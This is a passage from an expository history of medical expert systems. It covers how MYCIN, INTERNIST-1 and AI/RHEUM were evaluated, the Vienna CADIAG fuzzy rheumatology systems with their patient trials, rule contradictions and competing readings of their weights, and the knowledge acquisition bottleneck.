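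Letsinger looked for a pattern that might explain the disagreement and found very little. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over the cases and the prescribers. Some evaluators were more lenient than others, but this did not explain it, and there were only slight signs of rival schools of thought. Evaluators sometimes contradicted themselves. In 15 of the 800 ratings they rejected a treatment identical to their own, and in 22 they rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. Some apparently also considered the doses listed on the forms, which they were supposed to ignore.

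He also scored the evaluators' own prescriptions. Where an evaluator's treatment matched one on the list, he counted how many of the other evaluators had accepted it. On average, about 70% had, so MYCIN's 65% looks respectable beside the results of nationally recognised specialists. The evaluators' figure may be somewhat too high, because nothing stopped them from reading the ten prescriptions before they wrote down their own.

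The ceiling depends on the cases chosen. In six of the ten cases, a smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organism, so the prescribers had to rely on the clinical picture. Yu and colleagues expected more consensus on routine cases. Disagreement also weakens the test. If the evaluators had agreed no more often than they disagreed, every prescriber would have scored close to 40 out of 80, and a mediocre program would have looked as good as a specialist. The faculty members scored from 34 to 50, not far from 40, so the finding that MYCIN was comparable to them is weaker than it first appears.

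### When the reference standard is an opinion

The group considered using what happened to the patient as its reference standard but found it unreliable. If MYCIN covered the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then found a rare fifth that no expert would have expected, it would be hard to call the advice wrong. Recovery is also a poor guide, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong drugs. The group therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both later proved mistaken.

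Study 3 did include one factual check, whether the treatment would have worked against the organism eventually identified. The county hospital's doctors passed it in all ten cases, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of them, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. The check did not penalize overtreatment, which exposes patients to side effects and further infections. The group therefore still needed someone to judge whether treatment advice was reasonable.

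A test that uses specialists' opinions as the standard cannot show that a program is better than those specialists, and the program is marked correct when it shares their mistakes. This matters particularly when the rules also came from specialists, because those who supplied the rules and those who judge the advice may have learned the same wrong thing. Outside evaluators guard against local habits, such as Stanford's preferences in antibiotics, but not against errors common to the whole profession.

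Hiding the source of the advice addresses a different problem, prejudice for or against computers. It is hard to say how much that prejudice mattered. MYCIN received majority approval in about 75% of cases when the evaluators knew what it was and in 70% when they did not, but the diseases, cases and judges all differed. Seeing human scores alongside MYCIN's changed the group's view of the 75%.

When the question is which disease a patient has, testers can at least take the majority view of several specialists. The builders of AI/RHEUM, a system that advised on seven connective tissue diseases, counted a diagnosis as correct if at least two of three rheumatologists agreed on it. Politakis and Weiss (1982), in *A System for Empirical Experimentation with Expert Knowledge*, report that the program reached the correct diagnosis in 94% of 145 cases. Its builders had repeatedly revised the rules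 against a store of such cases, increasing their number from 35 to 147, so the figure may partly reflect rules fitted to the cases.

Cases with agreed diagnoses can also help locate faults, which an overall score cannot do. Politakis and Weiss built a program called SEEK to do this. In one example, the rheumatologists had diagnosed progressive systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs, but the rules had concluded "probable rheumatoid arthritis". SEEK traced the conclusion to Rule 72, which needed only two major and two minor signs of arthritis and no finding that excluded it. Over all the stored cases, Rule 72 had decided the diagnosis correctly 13 times and wrongly 7 times. SEEK also displayed a rule for sclerosis that had narrowly failed to apply.

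The expert could then tighten the first rule or loosen the second, and check the effect on every stored case. However, the method depends on the stored diagnoses being correct. If two of the three rheumatologists were wrong about a patient, SEEK would direct the expert to revise a sound rule.

### INTERNIST-1 and confirmed diagnoses

The test of INTERNIST-1 could reveal the doctors' mistakes as well as the program's. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a prominent physician, had developed it at the University of Pittsburgh to diagnose diseases across the whole of internal medicine. It used disease profiles instead of IF-THEN rules, but its builders had to make the same kind of judgments. Each profile listed the findings that could occur in a disease, with one number for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it.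 In alcoholic hepatitis, for example, fever scored 0 out of 5 on the first scale because it has too many other causes, and 4 out of 5 on the second because most patients have it. The program scored each disease for the findings it did and did not explain, and settled on the leading disease once it was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor.

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. In these case reports, an invited discussant reasons through the findings before learning the pathologist's answer. The program received only the findings available to the discussant. Its builders had used many of the journal's cases during development, but none from 1969. They counted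 a diagnosis as correct if pathologists had confirmed it or, for a clinical syndrome, if everyone agreed that the patient had it.

The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

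The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. In seven instances the program made a correct diagnosis that the clinicians or the discussant had missed. If the testers had used the doctors' opinion as the reference standard, as the MYCIN group had to, some of those successes would have counted as errors.

The 58% applies only to cases that INTERNIST-1 had some chance of solving. Miller and colleagues went through 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge, which they estimated to cover 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Excluding these cases was reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but a doctor with a new patient cannot know whether the program covers the disease. Project members had also read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the findings, which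 could have introduced bias if the same people then translated the case reports into the program's fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 findings.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use. Difficult published cases are a poor sample of ordinary patients, but they were useful for finding faults because their confirmed diagnoses let the researchers trace errors to their causes. Some errors came from the stored knowledge, such as a finding left out of a profile or given the wrong number. More serious ones came from the way the program used that knowledge.

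In six instances INTERNIST-1 attributed a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had a low blood potassium level, which can bring on a brain disorder in people with liver disease. The program diagnosed the brain disorder but treated the low potassium as its effect, so it never searched for the real cause. It could make this mistake because its disease profiles listed causes and effects together without distinguishing them. The program also counted closely related findings twice, such as the same bile pigment in the blood and in the urine, which unfairly favored whatever disease most commonly caused the pair. Warner's team had avoided this mistake in 1961 by merging findings that occurred together.

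Later tests used only difficult cases. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* compared the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 challenging cases from real patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of the cases, and the testers compared the programs' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. No program was best on every measure, so the ranking depended partly on which measures the testers chose.

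### Nine stages, and how far most systems got

None of these tests could establish whether doctors would use a program or whether patients would benefit. In 1984 the Stanford group set out nine stages through which a system should pass:

1. Design the system and define its long-range goals, including how to measure success.
2. Build a first prototype to show that the idea is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases, with comments from the expert and from users.
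4. Formally test the quality of its decisions.
5. Formally test whether the intended users accept it.
6. Run it as a service for an extended period in a trial setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Release it, with firm plans for keeping its knowledge up to date.

The order of the stages makes failures easier to interpret. If doctors reject a program at the fifth stage after it has passed the fourth, the cause is probably its explanations, the wording of its questions, the terminal or the time it takes, rather than its decisions. A program that fails the fourth stage goes back to the third for more work on its rules.

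According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, many systems never got past the third stage. Only a few had reached the fourth, chiefly MYCIN and the mineral exploration adviser PROSPECTOR, and essentially none had undergone a formal test of acceptability to users. PUFF, which a hospital had used every day since 1979, had gone further in practice than most.

Clinical evaluation was still rare at the end of the 1980s. Lundsgaarde (1987), in *Evaluating medical expert systems*, estimated that about 90% of medical expert systems had never been evaluated in a clinical setting. Wyatt and Spiegelhalter (1990) found that few had been rigorously evaluated and even fewer were in routine use. They proposed reducing evaluation to a laboratory test followed by a field test, in which investigators would find out whether clinicians used the system and, if so, how it affected patients' care and health. Study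 3 had been a laboratory test in this sense. Yu and colleagues had acknowledged in 1979 that MYCIN's effect on patient care, its cost, its legal implications and its acceptability to practising physicians remained to be investigated.

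## CADIAG in Vienna: rheumatology written as fuzzy relations

A group at the University of Vienna went further than most builders of medical expert systems by testing its programs on real patients several times. The programs, called CADIAG ("computer-assisted diagnosis"), covered several fields of internal medicine, above all rheumatology, the treatment of diseases of the joints and connective tissue. Logicians were still finding contradictions in the rules some thirty years after the first version.

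Klaus-Peter Adlassnig supervised the work. Two physicians, G. Kolarz and W. Scheithauer, documented the rheumatic and pancreatic diseases, and Kolarz's hospital in Baden, near Vienna, supplied thousands of patient records. The Vienna group came to use fuzzy sets throughout and attached two numbers to each link between a symptom and a disease, whereas the MYCIN group had decided against fuzzy logic and attached one number to each rule.

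### CADIAG-1 and its fixed categories

At first the group avoided numbers altogether. Dev, Sultana and Mitra (2017), in *Medical Knowledge and Fuzzy Expert System*, quote its reasons from a 1980 paper. Statistical programs tend to assume that symptoms are independent and that their probabilities stay the same across populations and over time. The group wanted a program that needed neither assumption and considered rare diseases as well as common ones.

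CADIAG-1, which dates from 1976, sorted each link between a symptom and a disease into one of a few logical categories. "Symptom" here includes laboratory results and X-ray findings. A symptom was obligatory for a disease if every patient with the disease had it, and facultative if only some did. It was proving if its presence was enough to establish the disease.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
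| Obligatory and proving | Heberden's nodes (bony swellings of the finger joints nearest the nails) and Heberden's arthrosis, the form of osteoarthritis that doctors define by them |
| Facultative and proving | Tophi (chalky deposits of uric acid salts under the skin) and gout. Most patients with gout have none, but a patient who has them has gout |
| Obligatory and not proving | A negative test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody, and seronegative arthritis, which by definition lacks it. Most healthy people also test negative |
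| Excluding | A positive test for rheumatoid factor and seronegative arthritis |
| Facultative and not proving | Raised uric acid in the blood and gout. Some patients with gout have a normal level, and many people with a raised level never get gout |

A symptom had the value 1 if it was present, 0 if it was absent and ½ if nobody had investigated it. Diagnoses took the same three values, with ½ meaning "possible". A patient with tophi was given the value 1 for gout. A patient with raised uric acid and no tophi was given ½, and ten more findings from the bottom row of the table would not have changed that value.

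Of the 15,814 rheumatology links the group counted, 96.8% were facultative and not proving. Only about 500 could prove a disease or rule one out.

Much of this is due to rheumatology itself. *A Prospective Evaluation of the Medical Consultation System CADIAG-II/RHEUMA* (2001) notes that rheumatic diseases rarely have a single feature that proves them, and that doctors usually diagnose them from combinations of rather unspecific findings. But CADIAG-1's categories were also very strict, since "obligatory" and "proving" allowed no exceptions. A finding present in 95% of patients with a disease and in almost nobody else went into the same category as one present in 5% of those patients and common in other people. Any physician would treat the two findings quite differently, but CADIAG-1 could not record the difference.

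### Two numbers for each link

CADIAG-2, which appeared in 1980, recorded it with two numbers between 0 and 1. The frequency of occurrence describes how often patients with the disease have the symptom. The strength of confirmation describes how far the symptom implies the disease. Adlassnig (1984), in *Fuzzy Set Theory in Medicine*, defined both as proportions:

frequency of occurrence = patients with both / patients with the disease

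strength of confirmation = patients with both / patients with the symptom

Suppose that a clinic has records of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with gout. These figures are invented.

| | Uric acid raised | Uric acid normal |
|---|---|---|
| Gout | 75 | 25 |
| No gout | 300 | 600 |

For raised uric acid, the frequency of occurrence is 75/100, or 0.75, and the strength of confirmation is 75/375, or 0.20. If 25 of the 100 patients with gout have tophi and nobody else does, tophi have a frequency of occurrence of 0.25 and a strength of confirmation of 1. Raised uric acid is therefore common in gout but poor evidence for it, while tophi are less common but conclusive.

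The old categories remain as extreme pairs of values. An excluding link has a strength and a frequency of 0, and a link that is obligatory and proving has 1 for both. Ciabattoni and Rusnok's *On the Classical Content of Monadic G~ and Its Application* cites a link of the second kind from the rule base, between the combination of rheumatoid arthritis, an enlarged spleen and a low white blood cell count, and Felty's syndrome. Links in between, which shared one category in CADIAG-1, now have a range of values. A strongly reduced platelet count, for instance, confirms lupus with strength 0.3 and occurs in it with frequency 0.5.

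Because CADIAG-2 also grades symptoms, the proportions need a small adjustment. A patient whose uric acid counts as raised to degree 0.6 adds 0.6 to the count of patients with the symptom. The same patient adds the smaller of their symptom and disease degrees to the count of patients with both.

The strength of confirmation depends on how common the disease is, which is one of the problems the group had wanted to avoid. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had gout, and raised uric acid were as frequent as before among patients with and without the disease, 15 patients with gout and about 327 others would have a raised level. The strength would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04, while the frequency of occurrence would stay at 0.75. Even a correctly calculated strength from the records of a rheumatism hospital would therefore be too high for a general practice, where gout is rarer.

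The group calculated some of the numbers from patients with confirmed diagnoses and got the others from physicians, who chose a word for each link instead of giving a figure. Each word stood for an interval.

| Frequency of occurrence | Strength of confirmation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1.00 |
| Almost always | Almost always | 0.98–0.99 |
| Very often | Very strong | 0.83–0.97 |
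| Often | Strong | 0.68–0.82 |
| Medium | Medium | 0.33–0.67 |
| Seldom | Weak | 0.18–0.32 |
| Very seldom | Very weak | 0.03–0.17 |
| Almost never | Almost never | 0.01–0.02 |
| Never | Never | 0.00 |

The program needs a single number to calculate with, so the group picked one from each interval, such as 0.75 for "often", 0.25 for "seldom" and 0.90 for "very strong". Physicians who described a finding as weak evidence chose the word but not its number. "Weak" was 0.25 in Adlassnig's 1984 paper and 0.20 in a 1986 version.

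CADIAG-2's rule base came to hold 1,781 symptoms, 342 diagnoses and more than 21,000 rules, nearly all of which link one symptom or disease to one other. In *Wissensbasierte differentialdiagnostische Unterstützung in der Rheumatologie*, Kolarz, Adlassnig and Leitich report 185 diseases in the rheumatological part and a stock of more than 3,500 case histories. These were too few to calculate most of the rules' weights, and Ciabattoni and colleagues report that the group estimated the majority by other means, mainly on the advice of physicians.

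### A patient with suspected gout

CADIAG-2 first converts measurements into degrees. In Adlassnig's example, a blood potassium of 5.3 mmol/l counts as "increased" to degree 0.60 and as "greatly increased" to degree 0. Suppose a patient's uric acid likewise counts as raised to degree 0.6, and the rule base contains the two links for gout given above: "often" and "weak" for raised uric acid, and "seldom" and "always" for tophi.

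1. The program takes the smaller of the symptom's degree and the strength of confirmation. For uric acid this is min(0.6, 0.20) = 0.20.
2. It compares the result with two limits. A diagnosis at 1.00 is confirmed, and one from 0.10 to 0.99 is possible. Anything below 0.10 drops off the list, a limit that Adlassnig described as heuristic. At 0.20, gout is possible.
3. The doctor examines the patient's ears and elbows and finds unmistakable tophi. Now min(1, 1.00) = 1.00, and since the program keeps the highest result, it reports gout as confirmed.

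If the doctor is only 0.7 sure that the lumps are tophi, gout stays at 0.7 and remains a possible diagnosis. If there are no tophi, it stays at 0.20. An absent symptom excludes a disease only if its frequency of occurrence is 1, and tophi occur in gout "seldom", so their absence does not rule it out. A present symptom excludes a disease only if its strength of confirmation is 0. The system has nothing between exclusion and some degree of support, so a physician who thought that a finding made gout rather less likely could not record that. Kiseliova notes that the successor, MedFrame/CADIAG-IV, added negative associations between symptoms and diseases.

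CADIAG-2 keeps only the highest result, so several weak findings support a diagnosis no more than the strongest of them does alone. MYCIN would have combined two findings of 0.20 each into 0.36, whereas CADIAG-2 gives 0.20 whether there are two such findings or ten. This is a serious limitation in rheumatology, where diagnoses mostly rest on combinations of unspecific findings, and the group dealt with it in two ways.

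One way was to write the combination of findings as a single rule. For example, lower back pain, limited movement of the lumbar spine, reduced chest expansion, male sex and age between 20 and 40 together support ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, with strength 0.90. Clancey had recommended such rules to the MYCIN group, but only a few dozen of CADIAG-2's 21,000 rules are of this kind.

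The other was a separate score for ranking the possible diagnoses. For every symptom that the patient has and that belongs to the disease's description, the program adds

0.09 × frequency of occurrence + 0.91 × strength of confirmation

so that the strength counts about ten times as much as the frequency. Raised uric acid brings gout 0.0675 + 0.182, or about 0.25 points, and tophi would bring 0.93. The score does let weak evidence accumulate, and it brings back an old difficulty. Four findings that are each "often" and "weak" make about 1.0, more than tophi alone. A disease for which the physicians had documented many overlapping symptoms could therefore climb the list in much the same way as INTERNIST-1's diagnoses did when it counted related findings twice. The group meant the score only as a guide while the doctor looked for something conclusive. To help with that, the program proposed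 further examinations that could confirm or exclude the diseases on the list, starting from simple and cheap data.

The choice of word matters most at the upper end of the scale. A finding can confirm a disease if it "always" indicates it, but not if it "almost always" does, however clearly the patient has the finding. Physicians who hesitated between these two words were deciding whether the program could ever reach a definite diagnosis from that finding. Whether "weak" is 0.20 or 0.25 makes little difference, since either figure makes the disease possible.

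### Tests on hospital patients, and why gout failed

Adlassnig's 1984 paper reports a test on 169 patients at a rheumatological hospital, each with one of five diseases: rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, Sjögren's disease, Reiter's disease or scleroderma. The program's confirmed diagnosis matched the consultant's in 77.16% of cases. Most of the other patients either had come in only so that doctors could check how well their drugs were working or were in the early stages of a disease. The program listed a possible diagnosis for almost all the early cases.

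A smaller trial, on 31 patients with pancreatic disease, mostly tested the score, since the program could confirm only two cancers. In the cases evaluated by the score, the clinical diagnosis came first on the program's list 50% of the time and among the first four 89% of the time. No tissue examination had confirmed the clinical diagnoses, so they were a somewhat doubtful reference standard.

In 1986 the group reported a larger test on 322 rheumatological cases. The program was correct in 81.7% of all cases but in only 38.3% of the gout cases. The gout result is surprising because gout is one of the few rheumatic diseases with conclusive findings, and its rules were among the simplest.

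Treatment was the main one for gout. Kolarz and his colleagues explain that the specific therapy for gout makes its signs disappear. In the example above, a patient on effective treatment would have normal uric acid and no inflamed joint, and perhaps had never had tophi. No rule excludes gout in such a patient, but none suggests it either. The hospital's doctors knew about the gout from the patient or from the drugs the patient was taking, and the program was marked against their diagnosis even though the signs had gone.

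Wrong or incomplete patient histories were another of the group's reasons for failure, so giving the history more weight was not a simple remedy. Adlassnig notes that patients may exaggerate or play down their symptoms, forget operations, and not know which diseases they or their relatives have had. Kolarz and colleagues concluded that a history should not normally count as high-grade evidence in a computer-supported diagnosis. Yet Adlassnig also wrote that the history very often contains the information that finally leads to the correct diagnosis. An experienced doctor can judge whether a particular patient is reliable, but a strength of confirmation is the same for every patient.

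Normal ranges that change with age caused a different kind of error. The sedimentation rate, a common blood test for inflammation, tends to rise with age, so a value that would worry a doctor in a 25-year-old may be unremarkable in a 75-year-old. Fuzzy sets do not solve this, because the gradual limit is the same for everybody unless physicians supply a separate curve for each age group. The system already had more than 600 fuzzy sets, so adding these curves would have meant asking the physicians many more questions.

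The remaining reasons are that rheumatic diseases overlap and that some findings belong to other specialties. A patient with rheumatoid arthritis may also have worn joints, so the findings match neither description cleanly. Reiter's disease can inflame the eyes and urethra as well as the joints, but a rheumatologist may record little about the eyes or urethra.

Few of these explanations involve a faulty rule. Most concern the facts about the patient, which further questioning of Kolarz could not have supplied. The explanations come from the people who built the system, so they call for some caution, but for gout they are convincing. Kolarz and his colleagues later reported the same pattern, with about 90% correct for rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases, clearly less for degenerative joint disease and only 40% for gout. They judged the system most useful for the rarer diagnoses,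 and so for doctors with less experience of rheumatic disease.

Other figures for the system's accuracy are higher. Ciabattoni and Rusnok cite 90% over 470 patients in rheumatology and gastroenterology, and Dev and colleagues cite 94% in a partial test of 100 rheumatic patients. These figures are hard to compare. The 1984 figure of 77% includes only confirmed diagnoses, whereas the 90% covers "confirmation and hypotheses generation", which is more lenient. The share of gout patients in a sample could also change the total by many points. The consultants who set the standard in 1984 were hospital rheumatologists, as Kolarz was. If they worked at his hospital, which seems likely, the test resembles the comparison of PUFF with the physiologist who supplied its rules.

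### Fifty-four outpatients

The evaluation published in 2001 was prospective and closer to ordinary use. The testers ran a CADIAG-2 consultation for each of 54 patients who came to a rheumatology outpatient clinic. They then compared the program's list of hypotheses with the clinic's 126 final diagnoses, an average of more than two per patient.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Final diagnoses | 126 |
| Diagnoses with no counterpart in CADIAG-2 | 26 |
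| Diagnoses that CADIAG-2 could have made | 100 |
| Of these, on the program's list | 94 |
| In the first third of the list | 82 |
| Among the first five | 48 |

The 94% is a good result for the rules, but it excludes the 26 diagnoses that the rule base did not cover. With those included, the program listed 75% of the patients' diagnoses and put 38% among its first five suggestions. INTERNIST-1's testers had faced the same problem and removed the cases their program could not solve. The Vienna study kept such patients in and reported both sets of results, which makes it easier to see what a doctor could expect from the program.

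The lists must often have been long. At least 34 diagnoses were in the first third of a list but not among its first five entries, which is only possible if the list had more than fifteen entries. A doctor who has to read fifteen or twenty hypotheses, one or two of them right, gets a useful reminder of diagnoses to consider but little help in choosing among them.

The testers named three causes: many patients were in the early stages of conditions that nobody could yet identify clearly, CADIAG-2 had few diagnoses compared with the number of known rheumatological conditions, and rheumatic diseases seldom have one conclusive feature. More rules could reduce the second problem. The other two are much the same difficulty that had put 96.8% of CADIAG-1's links into a single category. The two numbers per link let the program rank the possibilities but did not strengthen the evidence.

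### Searching the rules for contradictions

With tens of thousands of links, nobody could check by reading that the rules agreed with one another. Ciabattoni, Vetterlein and Adlassnig report in *A Formal Logical Framework for Cadiag-2* that an early search of CADIAG-1 found 17 inconsistencies among 50,000 links. CADIAG-1 was comparatively easy to search because its categories translate directly into ordinary logic. It is less clear what counts as a contradiction in CADIAG-2. If one rule supported lupus with a value of 0.2 and another with 0.3, the program kept the higher figure. It stopped with an error message only if it both confirmed and excluded the same disease in the same patient.

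Ciabattoni and Rusnok used a broader test, asking whether any set of patients, real or imaginary, could have records that produce the numbers in the rules. If no such set exists, at least one number is wrong. They translated the rules into formulas that distinguish 0, 1 and anything in between but ignore the exact intermediate values. They proved that for all the one-to-one rules, the ordinary two-valued version of the problem has a solution exactly when the fuzzy version does. This let them use existing programs, one that searches for proofs of a contradiction and one that searches for an example satisfying all the formulas.

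The search found ten groups of rules that could not all be true. The later account by Ciabattoni and colleagues gives eleven, each of them minimal, meaning that removing any one rule from the group removes the contradiction. One group concerns chorea minor, a disorder of involuntary jerking movements that can accompany rheumatic fever:

* IF chorea minor, THEN NOT reactive arthritis.
* IF NOT reactive arthritis, THEN NOT rheumatic fever.
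* IF chorea minor, THEN rheumatic fever, with strength 0.99.

Reactive arthritis is joint inflammation set off by an infection elsewhere in the body. The second rule comes from a frequency of occurrence of 1, because someone had recorded that every patient with rheumatic fever has reactive arthritis. Each rule might look acceptable alone, but together they imply that, for a patient with definite chorea, rheumatic fever is both almost certain and impossible.

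The program would not have stopped for this, because 0.99 is not 1. Under its rules for updating a diagnosis, an exclusion overrides any support short of full confirmation, regardless of rule order. Rheumatic fever would therefore have been excluded for the patient with definite chorea. If the doctor had been slightly less sure and entered chorea at 0.9, the excluding rule would not have applied, because it requires a symptom at exactly 1. Rheumatic fever would then have come out at min(0.9, 0.99) = 0.9, near the top of the scale.

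Ciabattoni and Rusnok took the rules back to physicians, who could not confirm the first or the third. The physicians considered 0.99 too high and said that both rules needed correction or deletion. In another group of rules, a symptom implied one disease with strength 1 and that disease implied a second with strength 1, but the symptom implied the second directly with only 0.1. The physicians said that the 0.1 should have been 1, and it was very likely a typing error. The program always kept the higher figure, so the mistake had done no harm in practice and nobody had noticed it.

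A further check, which used the exact values and treated each strength as a probability, found 695 conflicts. An invented example shows the largest class, with 420 conflicts. If 50% of patients with a certain rash have disease B, and everyone with B also has condition C, then at least 50% of patients with the rash must have C. The rash therefore cannot be linked to C with a strength of 0.3. Another 269 conflicts involved two mutually exclusive diseases that both belong to a wider group. If a symptom indicates one of them with a strength of 0.3 and the other with 0.2, it must indicate the group with at least 0.5.

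Such mistakes are to be expected when people estimate thousands of links one at a time. A physician asked how strongly a rash suggests C will not first look up what was said about B. Ciabattoni and colleagues point out that the inconsistency is infinitesimal when measured by how far the numbers would have to move, since replacing a 1 by a figure very slightly below 1 is enough to remove a conflict. That repair satisfies the mathematics, but it does so by allowing patients with the rash to be the rare exceptions who have B without C, which no physician had suggested. Somebody would still have to decide which of the estimates was wrong.

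### What do the weights mean?

The number of faults in the rule base thus depends on what its numbers mean, and there is no agreement on this. Ciabattoni and colleagues give two example rules for osteoarthritis. Pain on taking the first steps after rest supports the diagnosis with 0.4, and earlier surgery to cut and realign bone at a joint supports it with 0.2. A patient with both gets 0.4. In 1997 Daniel, Hájek and Nguyen objected that a user who receives such a figure may well ask, "How should I actually understand this number?" There are three main answers.

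**Compatibility.** Vetterlein and Ciabattoni, in *On the (fuzzy) logical content of CADIAG-2*, treat the system as a fuzzy logic, so 0.4 is the degree to which the patient's findings fit the pattern that would clearly imply osteoarthritis. This reading suits the way the program works, and a patient can fit the patterns of two mutually exclusive diseases without contradiction. Its weakness is that it doesn't explain why the program should take the smaller of two numbers rather than, say, multiply them. The only argument Ciabattoni and colleagues give for the minimum is that it depends on the order of the numbers and not on their exact size, and they doubt that anyone can say much more in its favour.

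Adlassnig's definition of the strength as a proportion suggests that it is a probability, and most doctors would probably read the figure as meaning that 40% of such patients have osteoarthritis. On that reading, the program's arithmetic is wrong. If 40% of patients with the pain and 20% of those with the operation have the disease, the share among patients with both could be almost anything, and there is no reason for it to be 40%. Picado Muiño (2010), in *The (Probabilistic) Logical Content*, accepts that this way of combining values is bound to break the laws of probability, as MYCIN's had, but considered it still an open question how far CADIAG-2 departs from them.

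**Possibility.** This reading keeps degrees of presence for symptoms and uses a separate measure of certainty for diseases. Each state of health the patient might be in is graded by how plausible it is, with at least one graded 1. The certainty of a disease is 1 minus the grade of the most plausible state without it. If the most plausible state without osteoarthritis has grade 0.6, the certainty of osteoarthritis is 0.4. Of the three readings, only this one distinguishes vagueness from uncertainty.

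It fails, however, in a situation that doctors meet every day. Suppose that a symptom supports one disease to degree 0.8 and another to degree 0.7, and that nobody can have both. Every state without the first disease must then have a grade of at most 0.2, and every state without the second a grade of at most 0.3. Since every state lacks at least one of the diseases, no state can have a grade above 0.3, so the requirement that some state has grade 1 is not met. Two strong but competing suspicions therefore make the whole theory inconsistent, even though a list of hypotheses is meant to hold such suspicions.

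Ciabattoni and colleagues call the 1997 complaint "untenable". They argue that the critics wrongly expected the program to output a probability, when it had started with compatibilities and treated them as such throughout. This seems a fair defence of the calculation but a less satisfactory answer to the user, who still has to decide what to do about a patient with an osteoarthritis score of 0.4.

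The defence also assumes that the weights were compatibilities, and it is doubtful whether anyone knows what they were. Some were proportions the group had calculated from records. Most were estimates, and a physician who chose the word "weak" may have been thinking of how many such patients turn out to have the disease, how typical the finding is, or how much it would change the next step. MYCIN's specialists had similarly mixed likelihood with danger. CADIAG's engine treated all these numbers alike. If the weights are compatibilities, a rash that supports B with 0.5 and C with 0.3 is no contradiction, and the rule base has about a dozen faulty groups, compared with nearly 700 if they are probabilities.

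The question remained relevant after the rheumatology system. By 2012 the Vienna General Hospital was using MONI, a program with rules of the same structure, to detect infections that patients catch in intensive care, and Ciabattoni and colleagues note that the same readings apply to it. Work on the logic of CADIAG-2 itself continued in 2021, when Adlassnig and two co-authors presented a new version of it at a conference, according to a list of talks published by the Medical University of Vienna.

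## Why experts could not simply state their rules

During the 1980s, most people who built expert systems believed that getting knowledge out of experts was the slowest step, and they called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Their explanations ranged from the nature of skill to the experts' lack of time. Researchers had measured some of these causes and only asserted others.

### How the bottleneck became a general claim

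DENDRAL's builders used the word in 1969 about their own project, and in 1977 Feigenbaum applied it to the whole field. He held that an expert program's performance comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge in it and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. If that is right, a better inference engine cannot make up for missing rules, and anyone who wants a better program has to go back to the expert.

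The bottleneck was one of his group's two reasons for building META-DENDRAL. The program derived its rules from the recorded spectra of known molecules instead of from interviews. In some tests it recreated rules the group had already obtained from its chemists. For a family of complex ring-shaped molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out, it found rules that experts judged excellent.

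Feigenbaum also wrote that much expert knowledge is private because experts are unable, rather than unwilling, to share it, since the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". As evidence he cited professional training, arguing that doctors serve an internship and scientists study under a supervisor because textbooks do not contain what the masters know. His argument rests on general experience and does not separate knowledge that nobody can put into words from knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down.

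His own figures suggest that talking to the expert was not the slowest step in building PUFF. The knowledge engineers worked for less than 20 person-weeks, and the physiologist for 50 hours or less. If both figures are near their upper limits and a week is 40 hours, the engineers worked about 16 hours for every hour the physiologist did.

By the end of the 1980s, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck was widely recognized. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, reprinted a 1989 article he wrote with Mark Musen, who also built medical expert systems. They reported that the expert systems then on sale had typically taken 20 to 50 person-years each to build.

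Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, traced the bottleneck metaphor to Feigenbaum's principle that a system's performance depends on how much knowledge it has, and the related phrase "expertise transfer" to Davis's work on TEIRESIAS. Together, the two ideas suggest a full container joined to an empty one by a narrow neck.

Nwana and colleagues also cited a 1989 British survey by O'Neill and Morris that does not fit this account well. The developers surveyed did not see questioning the expert as a problem in itself. They had trouble afterwards, when they had to make sense of the mass of material, organise it and represent it in a program. The hours spent on PUFF are consistent with this. But developers may be poor judges of what their interviews missed, so the survey does not show that the experts had told them everything.

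### Experts' accounts of their own skill

In 1983 Paul Johnson, who studied expert reasoning, named the best-known explanation the paradox of expertise. As people become more competent, they become less able to describe the knowledge they use. A student who has just learned to read chest X-rays works through a checklist and can recite it. A radiologist with twenty years' practice may see at once that something is wrong and then have to reconstruct the reasons.

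Musen and van der Lei made the stronger claim that experts asked about something they do routinely will often give a plausible and confident answer that does not match what they actually do. They relied on two nonmedical studies.

In one study, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various features of an investment. The researchers then used regression, a statistical technique, to estimate how much each feature counted in the brokers' actual decisions. The two sets of weights correlated poorly. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because regression has difficulty separating features that rise and fall together, but it is still hard to treat the brokers' stated weights as a description of what they did.

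The other study is closer to rule writing. Michalski and Chilausky questioned plant pathologists and wrote down their rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They also had a computer derive rules from a library of cases the pathologists had diagnosed, and these were more accurate than the pathologists' stated rules. Since the computer's rules came from the pathologists' own diagnoses, those diagnoses must have followed some pattern that the stated rules missed or distorted. The result does not show whether the pathologists were unable to state this pattern or nobody had asked them the right question.

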